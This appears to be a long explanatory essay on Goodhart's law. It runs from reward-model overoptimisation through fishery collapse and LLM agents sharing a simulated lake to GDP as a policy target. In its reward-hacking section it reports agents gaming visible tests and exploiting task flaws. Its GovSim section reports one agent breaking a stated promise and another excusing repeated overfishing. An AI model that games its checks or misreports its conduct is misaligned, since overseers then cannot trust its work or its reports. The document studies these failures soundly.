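gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. The turning point was thus predictable, but only because the researchers could consult the gold score, which real developers lack.

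Heavy-tailed errors are one possible cause of the fall in the gold score. Independent bell-curve errors cannot explain it, because the score would then have kept rising. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time but occasionally give an answer whose score contains an enormous error. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence from the original stays close to zero and its answers are no better. However, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit in the paper's theoretical model.

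Kwa and colleagues then sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that widely used open reward models are often roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Heavy tails are therefore a doubtful explanation for the falling gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

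### Staying close to familiar behaviour

If proxies fail in unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to keep the optimiser close to behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

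In one simulation, a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because, in normal traffic, faster speeds go with shorter commutes. When the program maximised average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy:

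true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy might do.

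They therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. Counting the situations reached as well as the actions matters in tasks with many steps. In an insulin-dosing simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward in five tasks, where higher is better.

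| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward in each task. A developer who cannot see the true reward could not choose the penalty strength that way. Staying close to the base policy also limits the gains. In the pandemic task, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, far better than any penalised policy.

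Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the worst-case true reward consistent with the correlation. This gives a tighter guarantee. With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² at 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Their policies also did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues across several environments. Both methods need a value for r, which a developer could estimate by asking people to rate a sample of existing behaviour. That is easier than limiting an angle across every possible policy.

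### Reward hacking in current models

Studies of current language models often use "reward hacking" more loosely than Laidlaw and colleagues do, to mean any attempt to earn a score without doing the task. A count of such attempts does not show whether more training would worsen performance on the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models learn to look good under evaluation without achieving what the developers wanted, and that this failure rarely looks like total collapse.

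*Better Call Reward* (2026) recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward while training a legal reasoning model. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The extra optimisation neither improved the true reward nor harmed it, which is a weak outcome in both the 2024 and 2025 senses.

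*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap may be honest error rather than gaming of the tests, since features that work separately can fail together.

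In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models with access to software tools exploited flaws in tasks at rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all from 2025. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every coding model he tested tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on the hardest problems. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on hard ones.

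## Maximising output from a living stock

A fleet that overfishes this year has less to catch next year because fewer fish are left to breed, whereas a coding agent can game one test without making the next one harder to pass. Anyone who wants to maximise the catch over many years therefore has a reason to leave some fish in the water, just as the farmer had a reason to keep some wild strips for the bees. How many fish to leave depends on how fast they breed, how much the owner cares about the future, what fishing costs and who else is fishing.

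### The largest catch a stock can sustain

In the logistic model, a standard description of how populations grow, a stock of N tonnes adds

rN(1 − N/K)

tonnes a year. K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are too few to compete for food. Growth is zero when there are no fish and zero again when the habitat is full. Between those points it follows a symmetrical curve that peaks halfway, at N = K/2. Putting K/2 into the formula gives growth of rK/4, which is the maximum sustainable yield, the most a fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock.

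Suppose a lake has a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000 tonnes of fish and an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 40% a year. At 500 tonnes, the stock adds 100 tonnes a year, and a fleet can take that much indefinitely. If the fleet takes 110 tonnes a year, it removes more than the stock can ever replace. A lake that starts full holds 500 tonnes after 20 years and about 384 after 30, but it is empty after about 40. The fleet lands its 110 tonnes every year until the fish run out, so a ministry that tracks only the catch sees no warning.

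Even a catch of exactly 100 tonnes leaves no margin. If a bad winter cuts the stock to 450 tonnes, growth falls to 99 tonnes, and the stock keeps shrinking unless someone lowers the quota.

### When an owner gains by emptying the lake

In 1973 Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed that a stock can be at risk even when one owner controls it and plans for the long term. In his model, the owner maximises total profit but discounts future profits at a rate δ, because money earned now can earn interest.

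In the simplest case, fishing costs nothing and the owner can sell any amount at a constant price. One more tonne left in the lake raises annual growth by r(1 − 2N/K), the slope of the growth curve. A tonne sold earns δ in the bank. The owner does best by fishing until the two returns are equal:

r(1 − 2N/K) = δ, which gives N = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

With δ at 5% and r at 40%, the target is 437.5 tonnes. That stock yields about 98.4 tonnes a year, slightly less than the maximum. In exchange, the owner can sell an extra 62.5 tonnes at the start, and interest on the proceeds is worth about 3.1 tonnes a year.

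If r is only 4%, the formula gives −125 tonnes, which means that no stock of fish earns as much as the bank, so the owner empties the lake. Selling all 1,000 tonnes brings in interest worth 50 tonnes a year, while selling half and fishing the rest at the maximum sustainable yield brings in only 35 (25 in interest and 10 in fish).

Fishing costs can reverse this result, because fish are usually harder to find when they are scarce. Suppose the cost of catching a tonne is inversely proportional to the stock, and equals its sale price when 200 tonnes are left. The owner will never fish below 200 tonnes, because every further tonne would lose money. The owner also has another reason to leave fish in the water, since each tonne left makes the others cheaper to catch. The table shows the stock that remains in each case, with δ at 5%.

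| Who fishes, and for what | r = 40% | r = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet taking the maximum sustainable yield | 500 | 500 |
| Sole owner, no fishing costs | 437.5 | 0 |
| Sole owner, with fishing costs | 560 | 341 |
| Open access, with fishing costs | 200 | 200 |

Harvesting costs give much less protection to species that gather in dense shoals, because the last few tonnes may be almost as cheap to catch as the first. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper studied owners whose benefit is not proportional to the catch. She found that if a species needs some minimum population to survive, extinction is the most profitable course at any discount rate when the starting stock is small enough.

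The last row of the table shows a different problem, open access. Anyone may fish, so someone who leaves a fish in the water is probably leaving it for another boat. New boats keep joining until the price only just covers the cost of fishing, which happens at a stock of 200 tonnes however fast the fish breed. With r at 40%, the boats together land 64 tonnes a year and make no profit. A sole owner would land about 99 tonnes a year and make a profit worth about 63 tonnes of fish.

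Giving one owner control, or getting the fishers to agree on a limit, can solve the open-access problem. Neither is enough to protect the fish when they cost little to catch and their numbers grow more slowly than money in the bank, since the fishers might well agree to empty the lake and share the proceeds. Profit would then fail as a proxy for a government that relied on it to keep the lake stocked.

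### The collapse of northern cod

These formulas assume that someone knows how many fish there are. People had fished for northern cod off Newfoundland and southern Labrador for some 500 years. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, declined through the 1970s and briefly recovered in the 1980s. Then the stock collapsed, and in 1992 the government imposed a moratorium on commercial fishing.

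Government scientists in the 1980s could not count cod at sea directly, so they estimated the stock partly from how much the offshore trawlers caught per hour. That figure stayed high while the stock fell. This can happen when the remaining fish crowd together. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of cod are spread evenly over 100 squares of sea, with 10 tonnes in each. If the stock falls to 200 tonnes, all in 20 of those squares, each of the 20 still holds 10 tonnes. Trawlers that can find them catch as much per hour as before, although four-fifths of the fish have gone. A research vessel that sampled all 100 squares at random would find an average of 2 tonnes per square.

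Catch per hour was an especially poor measure of cod abundance because skippers were trying to maximise it. The better they became at finding the remaining shoals, the less their catches reflected how many cod were left elsewhere. Canada also ran random surveys, but the results varied a lot from year to year. Inshore fishermen, whose fixed traps depend on cod swimming into them, noticed their catches shrinking. They warned officials and asked for lower quotas.

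Overfishing is only one explanation for the cod collapse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada blames extreme cold as well as overfishing for the wider collapse of the region's marine ecosystems in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. In the department's model, natural mortality among cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate at which only about 8% would survive a year even without fishing. It had previously been below 0.4, which leaves at least two-thirds alive. Some of the increase may really be unreported catches, though the model allows for those.

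The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. For most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing killed more of these older cod than natural causes did, and the stock had already declined once, from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. But it did not reach its lowest point until 1995, three years into the moratorium, which is hard to explain by legal fishing alone. Heavy fishing also leaves a stock less able to withstand a decade of poor conditions. In the logistic lake, a fall in r from 40% to 30% cuts the maximum sustainable yield from 100 tonnes to 75, so a fleet that kept taking 100 tonnes would empty the lake of fish.

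The commercial fishery reopened in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock (the mature fish) at 542,000 tonnes in 2026, with a plausible range of 423,000 to 696,000. It gives a 70% chance that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone", which starts at 80% of the stock that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Reported catches in 2025 were about 28,000 tonnes, less than 4% of the 1968 peak.

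The fishing union FFAW-Unifor welcomed the result in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) objects that the new label results more from changed benchmarks than from any meaningful increase in cod, and that the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted a few years ago. The first claim is overstated, because the estimated spawning stock rose from 1.2 times the critical limit in 2023 to 2.3 times in 2026 when measured against a single set of benchmarks.

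The point about benchmarks is sound, however, and the department largely concedes it. Its estimate of the stock needed for the maximum sustainable yield has fallen over successive assessments, so the cod's status has improved more than the increase in fish justifies. The latest estimate also leaves out tagging data from 2020 onwards, because they conflict with the surveys and reported catches for reasons nobody has yet explained. The department projects a 36% chance that the stock will shrink by 2029 if authorised catches stay at about 43,000 tonnes a year, and a 53% chance if they double.

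### Language models sharing a fishery

Experimenters can avoid the measurement problem by simulating a fishery in which everyone knows the stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called GovSim, in which five agents running on the same language model share a lake. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes, and the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tonnes.

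Growth in this lake peaks when 50 tonnes are left after fishing, so the agents can take 10 tonnes each every month, or 120 tonnes each over a full 12-month run. If they take 20 tonnes each in the first month, they empty the lake and get nothing more. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

Most of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full year in 53.3% of runs across the three versions, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Clark's argument cannot explain these failures, because fish that double every month grow faster than any plausible discount rate. Selfishness alone cannot explain them either, because agents choosing a catch without group interaction picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

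When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence telling agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, average survival rose by four months. They present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, so they may have done better partly because they didn't have to calculate it.

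### What discussion adds

Piatti and colleagues also removed the discussion phase for the four models that had survived most often, and overuse rose by 22%. Agents that could talk usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to a version of GovSim in which the regrowth rate varied at random. Groups with an elected leader lasted more than twice as long, although the leader could only propose a policy and each agent still chose its own catch.

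An agreement helps only if the agents keep to it. In a smaller fishing game with three agents, in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing and then took five fish. Its stated reasoning was that the others had caught so little that five would be safe. *Social Priors* (2026) placed one agent trained towards antisocial behaviour among four ordinary ones. The antisocial agent overfished, then promised to keep to the 10-tonne limit. It overfished again, calling this "unintentional and not a pattern", and the lake's fish stock collapsed a month later.

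Agents can also coordinate without talking if they reason about what the group should do. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts in GovSim with no communication. When agents were told to predict what the others would do, the total catch was 207. When they were told to work out from their shared situation how the group should divide the resource, it was 400. Identical agents that try to predict one another tend to make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way, which does not help them share.

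### Newer models

Later experiments generally report higher survival, but they changed the rules as well as the models. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the fishery version, which was easier than the other two in the original experiments. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used four agents with no discussion and rewarded them for what they left in the pool as well as for what they took, which weakens the incentive to overfish. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) kept the discussion but required each agent to have at least seven units of fish a round, from its catch or savings, to stay in the game.

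| Experiment | Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, all three versions | GPT-4o | 53% |
| Curvo and colleagues, fishery only | GPT-4o | 100% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 100% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0% |
| Borah, equal agents | GPT-5 | 100% |
| | o3 | 100% |
| | o4-mini | 40% |
| Rehm, standard fishery | GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |

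Each figure for a single model in the later experiments comes from only three to five runs. GPT-4o rose from 53% to 100% because the task became easier, while the model stayed the same. The wording of the task also affects the results. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish piles up, but kept the mathematics the same, most of the models that had failed with fish lasted the full 12 months.

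Across the eight models Rehm tested, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds in the standard fishery. This rose to 85% when agents could also write and vote on binding laws, such as catch limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five. The laws helped far less when Rehm gradually cut the lake's capacity from 100 to 56, too low to feed all five agents. Only 20% of runs then lasted without laws, and 25% with them.

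*Kant-Q* (2026) replaced the language models in GovSim's lake with simple reward-learning programs. Its method learns a single action for all the agents, so no agent can gain by taking more than the rest, as it could under open access. Each caught the full 120 tonnes, much as if one owner had set the catch for the whole lake.

Borah gave one agent, the king, the right to move last and take everything left. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero and o3's from 100% to 40%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100%. The king has the most power in the game but is not a sole owner, because the other agents will take part of whatever it leaves for the next round.

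A lake can last without meeting the needs of everyone who depends on it. In Rehm's standard fishery without laws, groups of five agents running on Mistral Large 3 never exceeded the sustainable catch, and the lake lasted in every run. But many agents caught too little to meet their own minimum, and on average only 1.6 of the five were left at the end.

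## GDP growth as a target and its environmental cost

GDP includes the timber and oil a country sells, but doesn't deduct the forests and oil reserves it uses up. Governments pursue GDP growth harder than almost any other target, so natural assets that GDP omits are at risk of being depleted, as the model of incomplete proxies predicts, unless losing them soon lowers output. That drop in output can be delayed, as when a fleet overfishes a lake for decades before its catch falls.

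### What GDP counts

Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $100, the miller sells flour to a baker for $160, and the baker sells bread for $300. To calculate GDP, statisticians count each business's value added, which is its sales minus the materials and services it bought from others, because adding up the three sales would count the wheat three times. If the farmer bought nothing, the total is $100 + $60 + $140 = $300, the value of the bread. To measure growth, they recalculate the total at the prices of a reference period, so that inflation is not counted as increased output.

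The rules for what GDP includes come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard most recently revised in 2025. The SNA relies on the prices people pay, so it counts a childminder's wages but not a parent's care. It also generally includes goods that households make for themselves, but excludes most services. According to the OECD's *Measuring natural resources*, a guide to the 2025 revision, electricity from a family's own solar panels counts even if the family uses it all.

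Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, who formerly led the governments of Iceland and Scotland, argue in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026) that GDP rises when someone fells a forest or cleans up an oil spill, but not when the forest is left standing. They are right that paid clean-up work counts as production, but GDP may not rise if the crews would otherwise have been building houses. The more reliable criticism is that GDP makes no deduction for the damage, such as the seabirds killed by the spill.

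Some omissions make GDP look too low. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) notes that measures based on market transactions poorly capture digital services that people use for free. A free online encyclopaedia that drives a printed one out of business can lower GDP while giving readers more.

### How a measure of activity came to stand for progress

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* opens its discussion by quoting this warning.

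IPSP (2026), the International Panel on Social Progress, describes how measuring industrial production helped Britain and the United States mobilise for the Second World War. The post-war rebuilding of Europe then made the accounts a lasting part of government, and they reached their full influence during the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Production was a fairly good proxy in those years because governments needed tanks and steel during the war and houses to rebuild bombed cities afterwards.

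The focus on GDP continued after the circumstances that gave rise to it had changed. The United Nations' *Introduction*, a draft of the opening chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts, attributes this partly to the success of the accounts. They gave every country credible, comparable figures, so people began to treat GDP as an indicator of well-being, although the statisticians who compile it routinely advise against this.

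Even a finance minister who agrees with statisticians that GDP does not measure well-being has reasons to raise it. The UN High-Level Expert Group points out that international lenders use GDP to classify countries, allocate cheap loans and judge whether a debt is affordable. New GDP figures are also published every quarter, while several measures of well-being are published two to four years late.

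### Selling a forest

Suppose a country produces $1,000 million of goods and services a year and owns a forest whose standing timber is worth $200 million. The trees regrow too slowly to matter. One year the country hires unemployed people to fell a fifth of the forest and sells the timber abroad for $60 million. The loggers receive $20 million of this, and the other $40 million is what the trees were worth standing. GDP rises by 6% to $1,060 million.

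If the country spends the whole $60 million on imported food and cars, it ends the year with $40 million less forest and nothing to replace it. It could instead spend the loggers' $20 million and invest the remaining $40 million in harbours or schools. Its wealth would then stay the same, provided the investments were worth what they cost. The table gives the first-year results in millions of dollars, assuming the country replaces its machines and buildings as they wear out.

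| | No felling | Fell and spend | Fell and invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| Value of trees used up | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| GDP minus trees used up | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Change in wealth | 0 | −40 | 0 |

If the felling continues at the same rate, GDP stays at $1,060 million for five years, until the trees run out. The country that spent everything then returns to producing $1,000 million a year. The one that invested has $200 million of new assets. If they earn 5% a year after upkeep, they bring in $10 million a year for as long as the country maintains them.

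Subtracting the value of lost trees from GDP corrects the exaggerated growth, but it does not show whether a country invested the proceeds or spent them on consumption. Showing that requires tracking wealth as well as income.

### Depletion in the 2025 accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, like wear on a machine. Under the previous SNA, from 2008, statisticians recorded depletion in the same account as earthquake damage, where it affected neither product nor income. The UN Economic and Social Council endorsed the new standard without a vote in June 2025, in its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

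The UN Statistics Division's *Consistency with the 2025 SNA update issues* (2026) defines depletion in physical terms as the fall in the stock of a non-produced natural resource caused by people extracting it faster than it grows. In money terms, depletion is the resulting decline in the resource's future economic benefits, valued at the price of the resource in place, such as oil still in the ground.

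Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus the depreciation of machines and buildings. The new SNA also subtracts the depletion of natural resources from NDP, but leaves GDP unchanged. According to the OECD guide, the new SNA makes growth in NDP the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, alongside growth in GDP. National statistical offices are expected to publish both, according to another chapter of the guide, the OECD's *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources*. The target date for full implementation is 2030, and the UN High-Level Expert Group expects many countries to find it hard.

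The change would have helped the ministry that tracked only the catch from its lake. When the lake holds 500 tonnes of fish, a catch of 110 tonnes exceeds the stock's growth by 10. When the stock has fallen to 200 tonnes, it grows by only 64, so the same catch depletes it by 46. The ministry would see a steady catch and rising depletion, as long as someone had estimated the stock correctly. Canada's statisticians could not have measured the depletion of northern cod correctly in the 1980s, because they would have relied on the same mistaken estimates as the fisheries scientists.

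The complaint that felling a forest raises GDP fits a timber plantation poorly. The UN Statistics Division's *Accounting for biological resources* explains that when people manage the growth of trees, that growth counts as output and the standing trees count as inventory, like goods in a warehouse. GDP therefore rises while the plantation grows, and felling it mostly withdraws timber from inventory. The 2025 SNA extends this treatment to all timber that people intend to harvest, however lightly they manage it. Depletion applies to the forest land, whose capacity to yield future timber may decline.

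Even a perfectly calculated net domestic product (NDP) would omit most environmental damage. According to the OECD guide, the System of National Accounts (SNA) counts natural resources only if they have economic value and enforceable ownership. This excludes the high seas, most of the atmosphere, and timber in remote parts of the Amazon where nobody logs. An oil exporter's NDP falls by the value of the oil it uses up, but not by the cost of the warming caused by burning it.

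### Inclusive wealth

The SNA values things at exchange values, the prices at which people trade them or could do so. Inclusive wealth is an attempt to value whatever future well-being depends on, even if nobody can sell it. Economists add up a country's assets, including its machines, its people's skills and health, and its ecosystems:

W = p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + p₃K₃ + …

Each K is the amount of one asset, and each p is its shadow price, the extra well-being that one more unit would provide now and in the future. By this measure, a country is living within its means if W per person does not fall. The OECD guide cites the UN Environment Programme's work on inclusive wealth and Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity as well-known examples. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari also mention the World Bank's measure of comprehensive wealth.

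In the forest example, suppose the trees felled in the first year had also given a valley flood protection worth $30 million. Nobody paid the forest's owner for it. At shadow prices, the country lost $70 million of forest, so investing the $40 million from the timber leaves it $30 million poorer.

Calculating that figure requires a value for the flood protection. Unlike a market price, which can be observed, a shadow price has to be estimated from a model of how forests, floods and future incomes affect one another. If the estimate for forests is too low, inclusive wealth becomes a proxy that includes the right features but gives forests too little weight, and a government that maximised it could still fell too many trees.

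Another problem with adding assets together is that enough new harbours can offset the loss of any forest. The UN High-Level Expert Group calls this a "sustainability mirage" and argues that governments should track planetary boundaries separately. In theory, inclusive wealth can avoid this problem if an ecosystem's shadow price rises so steeply near collapse that no plausible number of harbours could offset its loss. But setting that price requires knowing roughly where collapse would begin.

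### The UN expert group's proposal

In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed an expert group in May 2025. In its final report, published on 7 May 2026, the group recommended a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them taken from the Sustainable Development Goals that UN members adopted in 2015.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
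|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights, respect for the planet) | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions, biodiversity intactness |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, time spent on unpaid care, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

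The UN High-Level Expert Group does not want countries to abandon GDP. It says GDP's "track record speaks for itself", because higher output has let governments pay for hospitals, schools and roads, and has contributed indirectly to longer lives and fewer infant deaths. The United Nations' *Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) reports that co-chair Kaushik Basu said at the launch that moving beyond GDP does not mean giving up economic growth.

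The group complains that growth has continued while other things have got worse. In Eastern Africa, for example, median GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 between 2003 and 2014, while an index of how much original biodiversity survives fell from 73% to 68%. Someone who looked only at GDP would have missed this loss. The two trends alone do not establish that growth caused it, since a growing population can clear land whether or not it gets richer.

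The group could not agree on a single headline number to set beside GDP, but it describes two options. One adjusts household income for inequality, so a country with unusually unequal incomes scores lower. The other also lowers the score when health, air quality or some other dimension falls short of a benchmark, such as the median country's result.

Governments are now negotiating over the proposal. The United Nations appointed Spain and Guyana to lead the talks in April 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), a paper sent to member states on 4 September drew on more than 160 submissions. It reports that some contributors want no headline number, while others favour a few headline numbers or a single composite index. The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia. The roadmap sets out consultations, followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. The United Nations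 University has warned that a process this important may take years.

Mexico has already identified data for 21 of the 31 indicators, and the UK tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own. In their work with governments, Bizikova and colleagues found that statistical offices can assemble much of the data, but that getting ministries to use it in budgets is harder.

### The case for GDP

GDP might be an incomplete measure of welfare and still be good enough. Jones and Klenow (2010) tested this in *Beyond GDP?* by constructing a broader measure. They imagined someone about to live a random life in one country, not knowing whether it would be long or short, rich or poor. They asked what share of American consumption would make this person indifferent between a random life in the United States and one in, say, France. The answer depends on average consumption, inequality, leisure and the chance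 of surviving to each age.

French GDP per person in 2005 was 67% of the American figure, and French consumption per person was 60%. But the French lived about three years longer, worked far fewer hours and had a more equal distribution of consumption. Each of these advantages added roughly 10 percentage points to estimated French welfare, bringing it to 92% of the American level.

Across 13 countries studied using detailed household surveys, GDP per person and welfare had a correlation of 0.98, yet the median country's welfare differed from its relative GDP by about 35%. The correlation is high despite these differences because incomes vary so much between countries. If one country is thirty times as rich as another, misjudging either by a third hardly affects which ranks higher. GDP is therefore a good guide to whether people live better in a rich country than in a very poor one, but it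 is a bad way to compare living standards in France and the United States.

GDP growth also understated progress in their data. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew by an average of 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%, a gap mainly due to people living longer. These results are evidence against the claim that post-war growth brought no real benefits.

The correlation gives less support to GDP as a target. Jones and Klenow note that long working hours and high investment both raise GDP while reducing leisure and present consumption. A government could use either to raise its GDP ranking without making its people better off. This would be causal Goodhart, which a comparison between countries cannot rule out.

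The figure of 0.98 also does not reflect environmental damage, because their welfare measure does not include the natural environment. *Air quality in welfare accounting*, which builds on their method, reports that leaving out environmental factors can make a country's relative welfare look much too high or much too low. No measure of how people live this year can include losses that will fall on the next generation.

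### When a dashboard becomes a target

The expert group wants governments to build its indicators into their budgets, and lenders to use them when allocating cheap loans. If they do, the indicators will come under the kind of pressure that Campbell described for test scores. One indicator is the share of the rural population living within 2 kilometres of an all-season road. A ministry could raise this share by building a road that residents have little use for, or one that opens a forest to loggers. Another is the share of young people who are not in work, education or training, which a government could reduce by enrolling them in worthless courses.

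A road through a forest may improve one indicator while worsening biodiversity intactness. A dashboard of 31 indicators offers some protection because a reader who looks at all of them can see both changes. But the dashboard doesn't specify how much forest a road is worth, so a ministry with a limited budget still has to decide. People consulted by the UN High-Level Expert Group also warned that too much complexity could lead everyone to return to using GDP.

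A single headline number would settle the trade-offs between dimensions in advance, but countries could game it, as they can other targets. In the group's second option, a dimension lowers the score only when it falls short of the benchmark. A country whose air is cleaner than the benchmark could raise its score by letting the air get dirtier, down to the benchmark, in exchange for more income. Rewarding results above the benchmark would remove that incentive, but somebody would have to decide how much each further improvement is worth.

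### How fast emissions would have to fall

Better accounts show environmental damage but do not reduce it. Whether a country can keep growing its economy while doing less damage depends on decoupling, a fall in environmental pressure relative to GDP. Decoupling is relative if emissions grow more slowly than GDP, and absolute if they fall while GDP grows.

Suppose a country wants to halve its emissions in ten years. Each year's emissions must then be about 0.933 times the previous year's, because 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.5. That is a fall of 6.7% a year. If GDP grows by 3% a year, emissions per unit of GDP have to fall faster to make up for it:

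0.933 / 1.03 ≈ 0.906, or a fall of about 9.4% a year.

Over the decade GDP rises by 34%, so emissions per unit of GDP have to fall by 63%. The table shows how the required cut changes with GDP growth. The last column gives how long a country would take to halve its emissions if it could cut emissions per unit of GDP by only 4% a year.

| GDP growth per year | Required annual fall in emissions per unit of GDP | Years to halve emissions at 4% a year |
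|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 1% | 7.6% | 22 |
| 2% | 8.5% | 33 |
| 3% | 9.4% | 62 |

These figures support both sides of the debate over growth. Ending growth would reduce the required improvement by less than a third, so most of it must come from cleaner technology in either case. But if technology improves at only 4% a year, the task would take 17 years without growth and 62 years with 3% growth.

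### Evidence on decoupling

Some countries have clearly achieved absolute decoupling. Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues reported in 2019 that carbon dioxide emissions fell by a median of 2.4% a year in 18 developed economies between 2005 and 2015. Renewable energy was displacing fossil fuels, and energy use was falling, partly because these economies were growing slowly.

Offshoring cannot explain all of the decline in rich countries' emissions, though critics often object that these countries have merely moved their factories abroad. Researchers test this objection with consumption-based emissions, which assign the emissions from making a television to the country where someone buys it. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British non-profit, used this measure in a 2025 report and found that countries producing 46% of the world's GDP had grown while cutting their emissions since the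 Paris climate agreement of 2015.

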